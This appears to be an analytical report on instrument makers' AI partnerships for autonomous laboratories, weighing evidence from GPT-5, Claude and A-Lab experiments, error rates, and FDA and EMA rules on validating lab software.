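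Even if the quotation is accurate, Thermo Fisher could keep the promise without selling a finished product. A "first version" may have few functions, and "deployed" could mean that Thermo Fisher lends test units to a handful of customers. Asuncion calls the partnership "a product launch, not a roadmap item" and writes of "commercial units", but Pettiti, as quoted, doesn't mention a sale.

It also isn't clear what a "fully autonomous instrument" would be. In the London proteomics laboratory, an operator might load a plate and ask for the amounts of all the proteins. The mass spectrometer would then choose its scan settings, detect any fading of the signal, run a cleaning cycle and repeat the affected samples. Thermo Fisher could reasonably call this instrument autonomous. But scientists would still decide which cells to treat and what to try next, so a laboratory equipped with such instruments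 would not necessarily be autonomous.

A buyer could find out what the term means by asking how long the instrument has run without help, and which settings it can change and faults it can fix by itself. An instrument that can run for a weekend but stops when a needle is blocked would not suit a laboratory that plans to leave it unattended.

### What Thermo Fisher has launched

Thermo Fisher launched several instruments in the second quarter but didn't link any of them to Nvidia on its July earnings call. According to the transcript in StatementDog's *賽默飛世爾科技 (TMO) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, Casper named two new mass spectrometers, the Orbitrap Tribrid Apex and the Orbitrap Excedion, and the Vanquish Amplify chromatography system, which loses less of a sensitive sample. He also mentioned new AI software for proteomics, which he said gives customers "greater insights into their research". The software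 sounds like it helps analyse results rather than run the instrument.

These products may well use Nvidia's chips, as a lot of AI software does, but that alone wouldn't make them results of the collaboration, since any company can buy the chips.

The analyst Matthew Larew asked what had driven sales of analytical instruments and brought up customers' interest in the autonomous laboratory and lab-in-the-loop. Casper credited new products, academic customers and chipmakers, but didn't respond to the point about autonomy. No one from Thermo Fisher mentioned Nvidia on the call.

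This is only weak evidence of a delay, because the second half of the year had just begun. The October results would be more informative. Quartr's *Thermo Fisher Scientific (TMO) Q2 2026 earnings summary* covers the third quarter in one line about growth, profit margins, higher forecasts and better markets, which is too short to include most product news. It also summarises the company's presentation at a Morgan Stanley conference, where one theme was "AI-driven demand". The phrase probably means that AI leads customers to buy more from Thermo Fisher, which could happen without any autonomous instruments.

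Thermo Fisher had told investors to expect a first delivery and would normally want to publicise it. So most likely it either hasn't delivered an instrument yet or has given test units to a few customers who agreed not to discuss them.

### Automation without Nvidia

Thermo Fisher already sells a lot of automation that has no announced connection to the Nvidia deal. The most ambitious system is probably the Vulcan Automated Lab, introduced in 2025, before the collaboration began. Vulcan is for chip factories, where engineers use electron microscopes to check structures only a few atoms wide. Its robots and software link the steps from taking a piece of a chip to measuring it.

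A large part of that work is cutting the sample. A transmission electron microscope sends electrons through the sample, so the slice must usually be less than a thousandth the thickness of a human hair. A FIB-SEM carves the slice with a beam of ions while a second microscope shows the progress. Thermo Fisher's Optis FIB-SEM automates this preparation for advanced chips, according to SelectScience's *Optis FIB-SEM speeds chip sample prep*.

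Chip factories are a good place to automate because they examine nearly the same structure thousands of times. Engineers can program the software with roughly where a transistor should be and what it should look like. A biology laboratory may work with liver cells one week and bacteria the next, and the cells can clump, die or stick to the tubing. Vulcan is good evidence that Thermo Fisher can link instruments and robots, but it doesn't show that the company can build an agent that can handle an unfamiliar biological sample.

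The Glacios 3, a cryo-electron microscope, is closer to drug research. It takes pictures of proteins frozen in thin ice so that scientists can work out their shapes. Automation can help such a microscope find areas where the ice is thin enough and take thousands of pictures overnight. This is not an autonomous laboratory, because scientists still choose the protein and decide what to do with its structure.

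If Thermo Fisher later sells Vulcan or the Glacios 3 with an Nvidia agent, only what the agent adds would count as a result of the collaboration. Adding a chat window to a microscope that already ran overnight in 2025 wouldn't make the microscope itself a result.

### Why Thermo Fisher wants this business

Thermo Fisher expects more customers to run experiments mainly to produce data for AI models. Quartr reports that the company is developing automation products for this purpose as "data factories" become more common. A drug company might treat cells with thousands of chemicals and photograph the cells, so that a model can learn to predict how a new chemical will affect them.

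Some companies already work at a scale that people couldn't manage by hand. Recursion Pharmaceuticals can run up to two million experiments a week, as Robinson (2026), in *Danaher to Launch AI-Powered Autonomous Research Lab*, notes. If each experiment filled one well of a 96-well plate, this would take

2,000,000 ÷ 96 = about 21,000 plates a week.

Using plates with more and smaller wells reduces the number of plates, but robots still have to move them. A data factory therefore needs instruments that a robot can load and other software can control. If someone has to open a cytometer's lid and click "OK" before each plate, the instrument is of little use there, even if its lasers are excellent.

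These customers would be attractive to Thermo Fisher even if it earned nothing from AI software. Besides instruments, they would buy plates, reagents and servicing, and a machine that runs all night needs more of all three.

But better AI could also reduce the number of experiments. In the Toronto group's replay test, the agent typically found the best well with about half as many measurements as a random order needed, so a customer who stopped after finding it would buy less.

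Thermo Fisher Scientific expects the opposite. It argued at the Investor Day that AI will make drug discovery more productive, so its customers will invest more in new drugs and need more of its products. This is possible, but the extra research would have to be substantial. If AI let a drug company run 30% fewer experiments per project, the company would need

1 ÷ 0.70 = 1.43

times as many projects just to keep its total number of experiments the same. With 50% fewer experiments, it would need twice as many projects. Data factories could make up the difference, because they want large amounts of data whether or not any single experiment looks promising.

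Weak sales gave Thermo Fisher another reason to look for new demand. Analytical Instruments' organic revenue, which excludes the effects of acquisitions and exchange rates, fell 2% in the first quarter of 2026. That decline can't have caused the January deal, but Asuncion describes a longer period of disappointing demand from universities and government laboratories, whose funding was still low in May.

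In the second quarter the segment's organic revenue rose 7%, and its operating margin rose 4.2 percentage points to 23.0%. Larew pointed out that the comparison was easy, since sales had been poor a year earlier. If the first two quarters were about the same size, the segment grew only about 2.5% over the half-year. Still, the recovery came from ordinary new products and microscopes, so Thermo Fisher evidently doesn't need autonomous instruments to return to growth.

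Thermo Fisher already benefits from AI by selling electron microscopes to chipmakers, which use them to inspect their chips and are investing heavily to meet demand for AI chips. According to Asuncion, these microscopes bring in more than 3% of Thermo Fisher's revenue, which would be over $1.3 billion a year at the 2025 level. For now, it probably earns far more by helping companies make AI chips than by putting those chips into its own instruments.

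### What Nvidia gains

Nvidia wouldn't earn much from the computers on the bench. At the October price of $6,995, 10,000 DGX Sparks would cost laboratories about $70 million, less than 0.1% of Nvidia's annual revenue of well over $100 billion.

The computing behind the instruments could be worth much more. In a lab-in-the-loop, customers may retrain a large model in a data centre on the new data from each round of experiments. They also need computing to generate and test new designs between rounds. Each instrument that sends usable data to a model can therefore increase demand for Nvidia's larger, more expensive systems.

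Nvidia also wants developers to build on its software. In June, Nvidia said more than 50 companies were using its toolkit for scientific agents. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, compared the most advanced AI models to brains and called BioNeMo "the scientific toolbox". Many of those models come from other companies, such as Anthropic. Nvidia can accept this because its tools, and often the models, run on its chips.

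Nvidia has little reason to help only one instrument maker, because it earns money whether customers choose Thermo Fisher or Danaher. To win those customers, Thermo Fisher needs to offer something its competitors can't get from Nvidia.

### Nvidia's deal with Danaher

Danaher (2026) announced its collaboration with Nvidia on 14 October, nine months after Thermo Fisher announced its own. Besides Sciex, Danaher owns Beckman Coulter Life Sciences, which makes pipetting robots and flow cytometers, so it competes with Thermo Fisher for many laboratory customers.

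The two plans are very similar. Danaher also intends to use DGX Spark and BioNeMo, put computing beside the instrument, and feed results back into AI models. Robinson reports that work will start with a small group of "priority instruments" and may later extend to others, but doesn't name the instruments or give a date for the first product. The Danaher deal is therefore about as vague as Thermo Fisher's was in January.

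One difference is RAPIDS, Nvidia's software for processing large tables of data on GPUs. It would suit a cytometer, which can produce more than a million rows of data in a single experiment. RAPIDS could deliver results sooner, but they would still need to be interpreted.

Danaher and Nvidia are still exploring two other ideas, digital twins and "world models". Digital twins are detailed computer simulations of real equipment. A laboratory could use one to check whether a robot arm would hit an open centrifuge lid before moving the real arm. World models predict how a physical scene will change, so one might predict that a badly gripped plate is about to fall.

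According to Robinson, Powell says the work will help researchers "compress years of discovery into months". Faster computing alone can't do this. If cells need ten days to grow, a GPU that analyses them in one second instead of one minute shortens the experiment by only 59 seconds.

The Danaher deal makes Thermo Fisher's partnership with Nvidia less of an advantage, because both companies can put the same computer beside their instruments and run the same open models on it. Any advantage over Danaher would have to come from things Nvidia can't also give Danaher, such as Thermo Fisher's service records, the commands its instruments accept, and its sales staff.

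A shared computer may help a little with installation in laboratories that own instruments from both companies. But an agent still needs the commands for each instrument, and neither company has said that it will use the same commands as its competitor.

### Danaher's autonomous laboratory

A week before the Nvidia announcement, Danaher (2026) announced plans for its first autonomous laboratory, at the Cambridge, England, headquarters of Abcam, a Danaher company that sells antibodies. KSL's *Life sciences firm Danaher to launch AI-powered autonomous research lab in 2027* (2026) reports that the laboratory is due to open in early 2027.

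The laboratory will develop affinity reagents, molecules that bind to a chosen target. Antibodies are the best-known kind. If a researcher needed an antibody that binds to a protein in tumours but not to a very similar protein in healthy tissue, an AI model would suggest designs and machines would make and test them. The model would then use the results to suggest better designs.

Robinson names five other Danaher companies that will contribute, and their usual products suggest how they would divide the work. Integrated DNA Technologies could make the DNA that encodes each antibody, and Beckman Coulter's robots could handle the liquids. Cytiva and Molecular Devices sell instruments that could measure how well the antibodies bind, and Genedata's software could organise the results. Danaher worked with Automata, a London company, to develop the robotics and the software that coordinates the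 equipment.

If the laboratory works as described, it would reach Level 4 on Fox and Martens's scale, because the software would propose and run one experiment after another. People would still choose the target and decide whether the final antibody was good enough.

Danaher's chief executive, Julie Sawyer Montgomery, says researchers will get from an idea to a tested reagent "up to 8x faster". The laboratory hasn't opened, so this is a forecast, and Robinson doesn't report what Danaher is comparing it with. If the work now takes 16 weeks, it would have to take two. Suppose each round needs five days for making the DNA and producing the antibodies. Three rounds would then take

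3 × 5 = 15 days,

which already exceeds two weeks before anyone has tested the last batch. Danaher could do better with a faster production method or fewer rounds. It could also reach a factor of eight easily if its comparison includes the weeks that a sample spends waiting for someone to have time for it.

Danaher has chosen an easier problem than Thermo Fisher because, in its own building, it can select the instruments, train the staff and limit the work to one kind of product. An instrument maker that sells autonomous systems has to deal with each customer's samples, older equipment and safety rules. Danaher can also find faults before customers do, and it can sell the antibodies even if it never sells a copy of the laboratory.

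Danaher is also preparing its instruments for customers' laboratories. Luciano Lucas, who leads its work on autonomous laboratories, says the company is developing devices that are "easily controlled programmatically" and will also help scientists who work by hand. Beckman Coulter Life Sciences is adding its instruments to LINQ, Automata's modular automation system. Customers could start with a few linked machines and add more later.

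### Danaher's deal with Microsoft

In November, Danaher announced another partnership, with Microsoft. EconoTimes' *Danaher Partners With Microsoft on AI-Connected Laboratory Instruments* reports that the two companies are developing agents to help scientists plan, conduct and evaluate experiments. The agents will run on Microsoft's cloud, read the results and direct the instruments.

Danaher therefore has one partner for computing beside the instrument and another for agents in the cloud. This is a little like Thermo Fisher's arrangement with Nvidia, OpenAI and TetraScience, although none of Thermo Fisher's other agreements is mainly about controlling instruments.

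The Microsoft deal has clearer dates than either Nvidia deal had at its announcement. Danaher plans a first commercial application in 2026 and more instruments with agents in 2027. It announced this on 20 November, less than six weeks before the end of 2026, so the first application was presumably almost finished.

| | Thermo Fisher and Nvidia | Danaher and Nvidia | Danaher's Cambridge laboratory | Danaher and Microsoft |
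|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 12 January 2026 | 14 October 2026 | 7 October 2026 | 20 November 2026 |
| Main technology | DGX Spark, NeMo, BioNeMo | DGX Spark, RAPIDS, BioNeMo | Danaher's instruments, robotics developed with Automata | Agents on Microsoft's cloud |
| First result expected | Instruments in the second half of 2026, according to Asuncion | No date reported | Early 2027 | One application in 2026, more instruments in 2027 |
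| Known deliveries by early December 2026 | None | None | Not yet open | None |

Thermo Fisher and Danaher could both release products before the end of the year. It would be useful to compare what each product does without a person, because an agent that only suggests settings could reach customers much sooner than one that operates a mass spectrometer overnight.

### Other competitors and customers

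Tecan, a Swiss maker of pipetting robots, announced in June 2026 that it is also working with Nvidia. Without such robots, even an agent that ran the London laboratory's mass spectrometer perfectly would have to wait for people to prepare the plate.

Bruker, another maker of mass spectrometers, has an agreement with Atinary, whose software chooses which experiment to run next. Nvidia didn't clearly assign that decision to its agents in its January release. Bruker also owns Chemspeed, which makes robots for chemistry laboratories. It could therefore combine software that chooses experiments, robots that do the manual work and instruments that measure the results, at least for some kinds of chemistry, but it has nothing like Thermo Fisher's sales force.

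Some of the largest potential customers are building their own systems. Roche is developing autonomous laboratories and wants what Robinson calls "AI independence" in its research, though it also uses Nvidia's computers. Lilly is working with Nvidia directly. Such companies will still buy mass spectrometers and cytometers, but they may prefer to control them with their own agents. Thermo Fisher would then gain more from an instrument that accepts commands from any customer's software than from one that works only with Thermo Fisher's agent.

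## How well do AI-run laboratories work so far?

Thermo Fisher and Nvidia don't seem to have published any experiment run with their joint technology, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. The best studies show that AI can direct thousands of experiments and improve a recipe when a machine can measure the result within a day or so. It is less clear how much of the improvement is due to the AI, because people still do a lot of the work and few studies compare the AI with a simpler search method.

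### GPT-5 and Ginkgo's robots

The largest of these experiments connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to the robots of Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company with an automated laboratory in Boston. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes how the model looked for a cheaper way to make proteins without living cells. In this method, scientists break open bacteria and keep the contents, called the lysate. They add DNA that encodes the protein, along with salts, amino acids and a source of energy, and the lysate makes the protein. GPT-5's task was to minimize the cost per gram of a protein that glows green.

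Each round had four steps:

1. GPT-5 designed plates with 384 wells. Each plate had 78 recipes in four copies, and the remaining wells held controls and known amounts of the protein.
2. A program checked the designs against rules that Ginkgo's staff had written, such as the permitted volumes, and rejected any that the robots couldn't carry out.
3. Robots dispensed the liquids, incubated the plates, usually for 20 hours, and measured how brightly each well glowed.
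4. Software sent the results back to GPT-5, which interpreted them, wrote laboratory notes and designed the next plates.

| Round | Plates | Recipes | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 started without any example recipes |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | Results from the first round |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | Some extra ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | Internet access, analysis tools, a rival group's paper, better DNA and lysate |
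| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | Little change in method |
| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | A new way of scoring GPT-5's designs |

The six rounds took six months. Smith and colleagues give a total of 29,527 recipes, although their figures for the rounds add up to 28,008. About 100 more plates brought the total to roughly 36,000 recipes, the number both companies publicised.

The best recipe made the protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698, which Michael Jewett's research group published in 2025. The yield rose by 27%, from 2.39 to 3.04 grams per litre. Ginkgo Bioworks now sells the improved mix, which suggests that the company is confident it works. But OpenAI and Ginkgo funded the study and employed all its authors. They also compared the new recipe's cost with the published $698 instead of running both recipes side by side, which would have been a fairer test because lysate varies between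 batches and laboratories.

### How much of the gain came from GPT-5?

People chose the problem, wrote all the protocols for the robots, and prepared and loaded the materials. In the first round, GPT-5 flagged that copies of the same recipe gave very different yields, varying by more than 40% on some plates. Ginkgo's staff diluted some solutions so that the machines could dispense them more accurately, and changed others that tended to form solids. The typical variation then fell to 17%. Staff also bought new ingredients for GPT-5's recipes and retested the best recipes by hand in small tubes. The $422 figure comes from those tubes, where the mixture gets more oxygen than in a 384-well plate.

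The biggest improvement came in the fourth round, but the team changed several things at once, so their effects can't be separated. GPT-5 was given the internet, a computer and Jewett's paper, and Ginkgo improved the DNA and the lysate. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, reports that Jewett called the new recipe "broadly similar" to his own and said it was hard to know how much his group's work had helped. However, before GPT-5 saw the paper, it had already suggested replacing some expensive building blocks of RNA with cheaper ones, a substitution that was central to the Jewett group's own savings.

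The published figures allow a rough check on where the savings came from. The old recipe cost $1,676 per litre. The new one cost

$422 per gram × 3.04 grams per litre = $1,283 per litre,

which is $393 less. Lysate and DNA made up more than 90% of the old cost, so even if every other ingredient had been free, the saving would have been less than $168. More than half of the $393 must therefore have come from using less lysate and DNA. The new recipes do contain less of both, but Ginkgo's standard protocol put the same amounts in every well, so GPT-5 apparently didn't choose them. Its main contribution was probably to find mixtures that still gave a high yield with less of the expensive ingredients. This is useful, but the better lysate and DNA must have helped too.

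The experiment also had no control group. For comparison, the team could have given the same robots to a standard optimisation program, which predicts the yield of untested recipes and picks the most promising or uncertain ones to test next. GPT-5 had about 24 times as many attempts as Jewett's group, which tested 1,231 recipes. A much simpler method might also have beaten the record with as many attempts as GPT-5 had.

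The recipe also does not work reliably for other proteins. When Smith and colleagues tried one of their best mixtures on 12 others, a standard test showed six and a more sensitive one detected nine. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the result covers one protein and one system, and that improving the protocols required human oversight.

Few of GPT-5's errors reached the robots. Only two of the 480 plates had fundamental design flaws. On one, a unit conversion error left every well with only two sugars. However, the team had asked for twice as many designs as it needed because some failed the automatic check. Without that check, GPT-5's error rate would have been higher.

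### Other experiments from 2026

Protein design provides the closest thing to a human control group. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that the company asked its Claude models to design small proteins that each stick to one of 15 targets, an early step in developing some drugs. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested 1,320 designs. Of these, 354 (27%) stuck to their target, including at least one design for 14 of the 15 targets.

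Adaptyv Bio had already run a competition for one of the targets, RBX1. About 3.7% of the entrants' designs worked, compared with 40% of Claude Mythos Preview's. This comparison is good because it uses the same target, but the entrants may have had far less computing power than Claude, which could use up to 2,500 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips for each target. Anthropic also compares Claude with a typical success rate of 10–15%, but this is weaker evidence because that rate comes from a public database that includes other targets, and some targets are much harder than others. For example, none of Claude's 90 designs for maltose-binding protein had a confirmed effect.

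Claude worked with very little human help, but it wasn't running a laboratory. People ordered the designs, the two companies tested them, and Claude didn't use the results to design a second round. Adaptyv Bio's conclusion that Claude is "at least expert-level" at operating protein design software is fair.

In the same article, Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could interpret raw instrument files, a task closer to what Thermo Fisher wants from AI. Claude took 19 minutes to analyze a file from a chromatography system linked to a mass spectrometer, and put the compound's purity at 96.4%, against the laboratory's 96.33%. It was initially wrong about two of four peaks in nuclear magnetic resonance data, but corrected itself. The test covered only one sample. Laboratory staff spend only about two minutes of hands-on time processing such a resonance spectrum, so Claude, which took 23 minutes,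 saves them time only if nobody has to supervise it.

Other systems cover different parts of the work. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proposes hypotheses and experiments and analyses the data, while people do the bench work. *This AI scientist can run an X-ray experiment* (Poltorak, 2026) covers an agent that sets up and runs the measurements and can change its approach partway through. Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory split control of a materials laboratory called Polybot between people and an AI advisor, according to the University of Chicago's *AI advisor helps self-driving labs share control*. They expect this to work better than putting either one in charge.

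*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) discusses a test of AI agents on atomic-force microscopes, which trace a surface with a very fine tip. The agents' scores on written questions didn't reliably predict how well they did in the laboratory. A buyer should therefore ask an instrument maker for results from real runs and give little weight to such scores.

None of these studies reports using the technology that Thermo Fisher and Nvidia are developing together. Ginkgo used some of Thermo Fisher's incubators and plates, and Claude used Nvidia's chips, but any laboratory can buy these products separately.

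### 950 agents and a database

AI can work much faster when it only has to examine existing data. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* introduced the company's new biology laboratory and its first result. Claude agents searched DNA databases for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Biologists already use reverse transcriptases in many laboratory tests.

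About 950 AI agents took part in Anthropic's search for new enzyme systems (Bassi, *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, 2026). They examined more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases in 21 hours (Trader-Zeitung, *Thermo Fisher*, 2026). They found 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them down to 20 for further study (The Express Tribune, *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system*, 2026).

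One candidate that stood out comes from very large viruses that infect bacteria. The gene for the enzyme sits near a row of repeated DNA units, each about 200 letters long. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues write in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that Claude noticed the repeats by reading the DNA directly. A conventional search program could easily have missed them because it looks only for features specified in advance.

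Some laboratory evidence supports the finding. Yoon and colleagues report that during infection of *Staphylococcus* bacteria, the repeats are copied into large amounts of RNA and appear as separate pieces. This suggests that the system is active, but Anthropic doesn't know what it does, and its resemblance to CRISPR doesn't make it a gene-editing tool. About two weeks after the announcement, Hunt (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that it was controversial.

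Trader-Zeitung, a German investors' newspaper, argues that such discoveries will increase demand for laboratory automation and mentions Thermo Fisher and Nvidia's plans. The argument is reasonable, since one person who needed two weeks per candidate would take about 135 years to test all 3,500. But Anthropic's agents discarded more than 99% of the candidates without experiments, and better software might discard even more.

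### Coscientist and the A-Lab

Robots ran long series of experiments before language models could plan them. In 2020, a mobile robot chemist carried out 688 experiments in eight days, according to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026). Two systems from 2023 attracted much more attention.

Coscientist, from Carnegie Mellon University, was one of the first language-model agents to plan and carry out chemistry experiments. It used GPT-4 to search for information and write commands for a pipetting robot, and it made the products of two textbook reactions. People moved the plates between machines. Because the reactions were already known, the experiment showed that a language model could operate lab equipment but not that it could discover anything.

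In 17 days, the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reportedly made 41 of the 58 new inorganic compounds it attempted (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave it a list of compounds that computer models predicted to be stable. The A-Lab chose the ingredients and heating conditions, robots mixed and baked the powders, and software identified the products by X-ray diffraction, which reveals how the atoms in a crystal are arranged.

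Robert Palgrave of University College London and Leslie Schoop of Princeton University concluded that the A-Lab had found no new materials. One of their objections was that its predictions ignored disorder. In many crystals, atoms of two elements share the same set of positions at random, but the predictions assumed that each element had its own positions. Palgrave told Chemistry World (2024) that two thirds of the "new" compounds were just ordered versions of known disordered ones. He also called the automated X-ray analysis "very beginner" work that had misidentified some products. Palgrave and Schoop's group later published the critique in a journal as *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues).

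Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied in December 2023 with more data, which he said confirmed that the laboratory had made the compounds. He agreed that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. This is only a partial answer, because interpreting results is part of what makes a laboratory autonomous, so poor analysis is a fault in the system being tested.

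The A-Lab team corrected its paper in January 2026. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, in *Author Correction*, say that "new" was meant to mean new to their prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They also removed one compound that had been in the software's training data by mistake and reanalysed the other 40 reported successes by hand. They confirmed 36 and found four inconclusive. The success rate is therefore now

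36 ÷ 57 = 63%,

down from 71%. Reviewers checked the new analysis, so the A-Lab probably did make most of its targets. But the critics were right about the claim that drew the most attention, and it took more than two years to correct a result that the laboratory had produced in 17 days.

### How to measure performance

Companies can make almost any autonomous laboratory look good by choosing the right number. Four measures together give a fairer picture.

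*Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) counts a system as autonomous if it can complete its cycle without a step that requires human approval. People may still watch it and stop it in an emergency, so a laboratory could meet this definition even under constant supervision. A laboratory manager should therefore count the hours people spend on preparation, supervision and repairs, as well as the number of human interventions per run. Smith and colleagues describe these tasks at Ginkgo but don't give the hours.

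**Throughput.** Ginkgo tested about 200 recipes a day on average, compared with 86 experiments a day for the mobile robot chemist and 21 for the A-Lab. These numbers are of little use for judging which system is better, because mixing a drop of liquid is far quicker than baking a powder. Throughput is most useful for comparing two ways of doing the same task, and it should exclude failed experiments.

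**Repeatability.** Ginkgo's typical variation of 17% is easier to interpret with a short calculation. With four copies of each recipe, the average has an uncertainty of about

17% ÷ √4 = 8.5%.

If one recipe appears to be 10% better than another on a single plate, the difference could easily be luck. The problem gets worse when a model picks the best of thousands of recipes, because many of those it picks will have scored well by chance. Ginkgo was therefore right to retest its best recipes, but some results remained uncertain even then. One recipe averaged 0.72 grams per litre in 384-well plates, nearly three times the old yield, but the standard deviation across eight copies was 0.38, so the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.0.

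Software has to be repeatable too. Luebbert and colleagues asked several AI agents to retrieve virus sequences from a public database, and even the best models weren't consistently accurate. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% when the team gave the agents a conventional program that always handles the same request in the same way. Laboratories should probably use such programs for tasks with a fixed correct procedure, and use language models for the rest.

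**The gain over a standard search method** is the best measure of what the AI adds, though few of the studies report it. The Toronto group did, but only against a random order. For the Ginkgo experiment, a good test would give GPT-5, an optimisation program and a random search the same number of plates, ingredients and rounds.

None of these measures shows whether the AI's explanation is right. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can run a correct protocol, get a real measurement and still invent the reason for it. One explanation from GPT-5, for example, was that a cheap ingredient called spermidine raises yields by stabilising RNA and the machinery that makes proteins. In the last round, recipes with spermidine had about twice the median yield of those without it, but GPT-5 may have added spermidine mostly to recipes that were already good. Checking this would require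 running the same recipes with and without spermidine. Smith and colleagues say that this explanation and others from GPT-5 need further testing.

### How errors add up

A long experiment can fail often even if each step is reliable. If every step succeeds with probability *p* and the failures are independent, all *n* steps succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. For 20 steps,

0.99²⁰ = 0.82 and 0.999²⁰ = 0.98.

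| Steps | All succeed, at 99% per step | All succeed, at 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 98% |
| 50 | 61% | 95% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |

If a laboratory ran 480 plates, as Ginkgo did, and each plate went through 20 steps, it would lose about 87 plates if each step were 99% reliable and about 10 if each were 99.9% reliable. An instrument advertised as "99% reliable" per step would therefore need attention several times a week in a busy laboratory.

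Detecting and repeating failed steps can help as much as better hardware. If the system detects nine out of ten failures and successfully repeats those steps, only about 0.1% of steps still go wrong, and about 98% of the 20-step runs succeed. This works for errors like a dropped pipette tip, but not for steps that can't be repeated, such as adding the wrong chemical to a well.

Unnoticed errors do the most damage because the model learns from them. Ginkgo's plate of sugars produced no protein, so the mistake was obvious. If a clogged nozzle had delivered half the DNA to every well, the plate would have glowed faintly, and GPT-5 might have classified 78 good recipes as bad and avoided similar ones in the next round.

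Real failures are often not independent either. A solution that forms solids can spoil every plate made from the same bottle. Because such failures cluster, the formula can overestimate how many runs fail, but the laboratory may lose a whole week's work at once.

### Which tasks suit an autonomous laboratory?

Autonomous laboratories work best on tasks that are fast, cheap and easy to score. Ginkgo's experiment was close to ideal. The robots usually had a result in about a day, and brightness is easy for a machine to measure. At the old recipe's price, the ingredients for one reaction of 20 microlitres cost

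$1,676 per litre × 0.00002 litres = about 3 cents.

GPT-5 could be wrong thousands of times and still succeed. King lists similar uses for self-driving laboratories, such as improving catalysts, formulations and manufacturing processes, where the goal is usually to raise or lower a number.

The A-Lab's task was also fairly fast and cheap, but its results were hard to judge. Susan Latturner, a chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World that the approach seems to suit molecular compounds better. Changing a molecular compound's composition usually changes its structure in an obvious way, while some atoms in an inorganic crystal can be replaced with almost no change to its X-ray pattern. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* similarly predicts that checking results will limit autonomous laboratories more than handling samples will.

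The experiment on frozen T cells would fall in between. A cytometer can count living cells in seconds, but some cells die later, so an agent that scored each solution immediately after thawing could favor ones that don't keep cells alive. The laboratory could let the agent screen many solutions this way, then have people retest the best ones on cells from new donors and count the living cells a day after thawing.

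AI-run laboratories are poorly suited to unfamiliar procedures. *LabEvolver* (2026) presents an agent that learns from its own experience with laboratory robots, but the agent still relies on skills and safety rules that people designed, which may limit how well it handles new operations and new kinds of failure. A laboratory that repeats one procedure for months, as a chip factory does, can justify the work of building and testing those skills.

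Having AI choose the next experiment helps least when experiments are slow. A laboratory that gets results in a day can complete about 30 rounds a month, but if cells need ten days to grow, it can complete only three. A mouse study that lasts six months allows two rounds a year, so the scientists would do better to focus on designing the first round well.

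## What must be checked before an AI agent runs laboratory equipment?

How much a laboratory must check depends mainly on how it will use the results. A university group that lets an agent search for a better dye can largely make its own rules, as long as it follows the law on safety and hazardous materials. A laboratory that tests a medicine before patients take it must be able to show, years later, how it got every number.

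### Research and regulated laboratories

Regulated laboratories follow GxP, a family of quality rules in which the x stands for the field. Good laboratory practice applies to safety studies before human trials, good clinical practice to the trials, and good manufacturing practice (GMP) to making and testing the medicines. Each result must be traceable to a sample, a method and a person. The laboratory must also validate its computer systems, which means documenting evidence that they reliably work as intended.

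Whether these rules apply depends on how an instrument is used. A laboratory that uses a flow cytometer to compare freezing solutions for T cells is doing research, but GMP applies when it uses the same instrument to count the living cells in a batch that a hospital is about to give a patient. An agent from Thermo Fisher could therefore be ready for research customers long before it is ready for regulated ones, and the first autonomous instruments will probably go to research laboratories.

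### The rules in late 2026

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) have several relevant documents, but most are drafts or advice.

| Document | Status | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 21 CFR Part 11 | In force since 1997 | Electronic records that FDA rules require |
| FDA guidance on software assurance | Final since September 2025, not binding | Software that medical device makers use for production and quality |
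| FDA guidance on AI in drug decisions | Draft since January 2025 | AI that produces evidence about a drug |
| Joint FDA and EMA principles | Published in January 2026, not binding | AI that produces evidence about a drug |
| EU Annex 22 | Draft since July 2025 | AI in the manufacture of medicines |

Under Part 11, a laboratory must validate its system, restrict access to it, and keep a time-stamped audit trail of every entry that creates, changes or deletes a record. A change must not hide the earlier value. Each electronic signature belongs to one person, so an agent can't sign for a result. The agent also shouldn't work under a technician's login, because the audit trail would attribute its changes to the technician.

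The software assurance guidance lets a company adjust its testing to the harm a failure could cause. Software that decides whether a heart valve passes inspection would need much more testing than software that schedules routine cleaning. Drug laboratories can use the same approach, although the FDA wrote the guidance for medical device makers.

FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is closer to what Thermo Fisher's customers do. It recommends that a company define exactly what the model is for, then assess the risk, which depends on how much a decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. The company would then test the model to a standard that matches the risk and document the results. If the evidence is too weak, the company could confirm the model's answer with another method or not use the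 model for that purpose. The FDA also recommends tracking software versions and, when a person works with the model, testing the two together.

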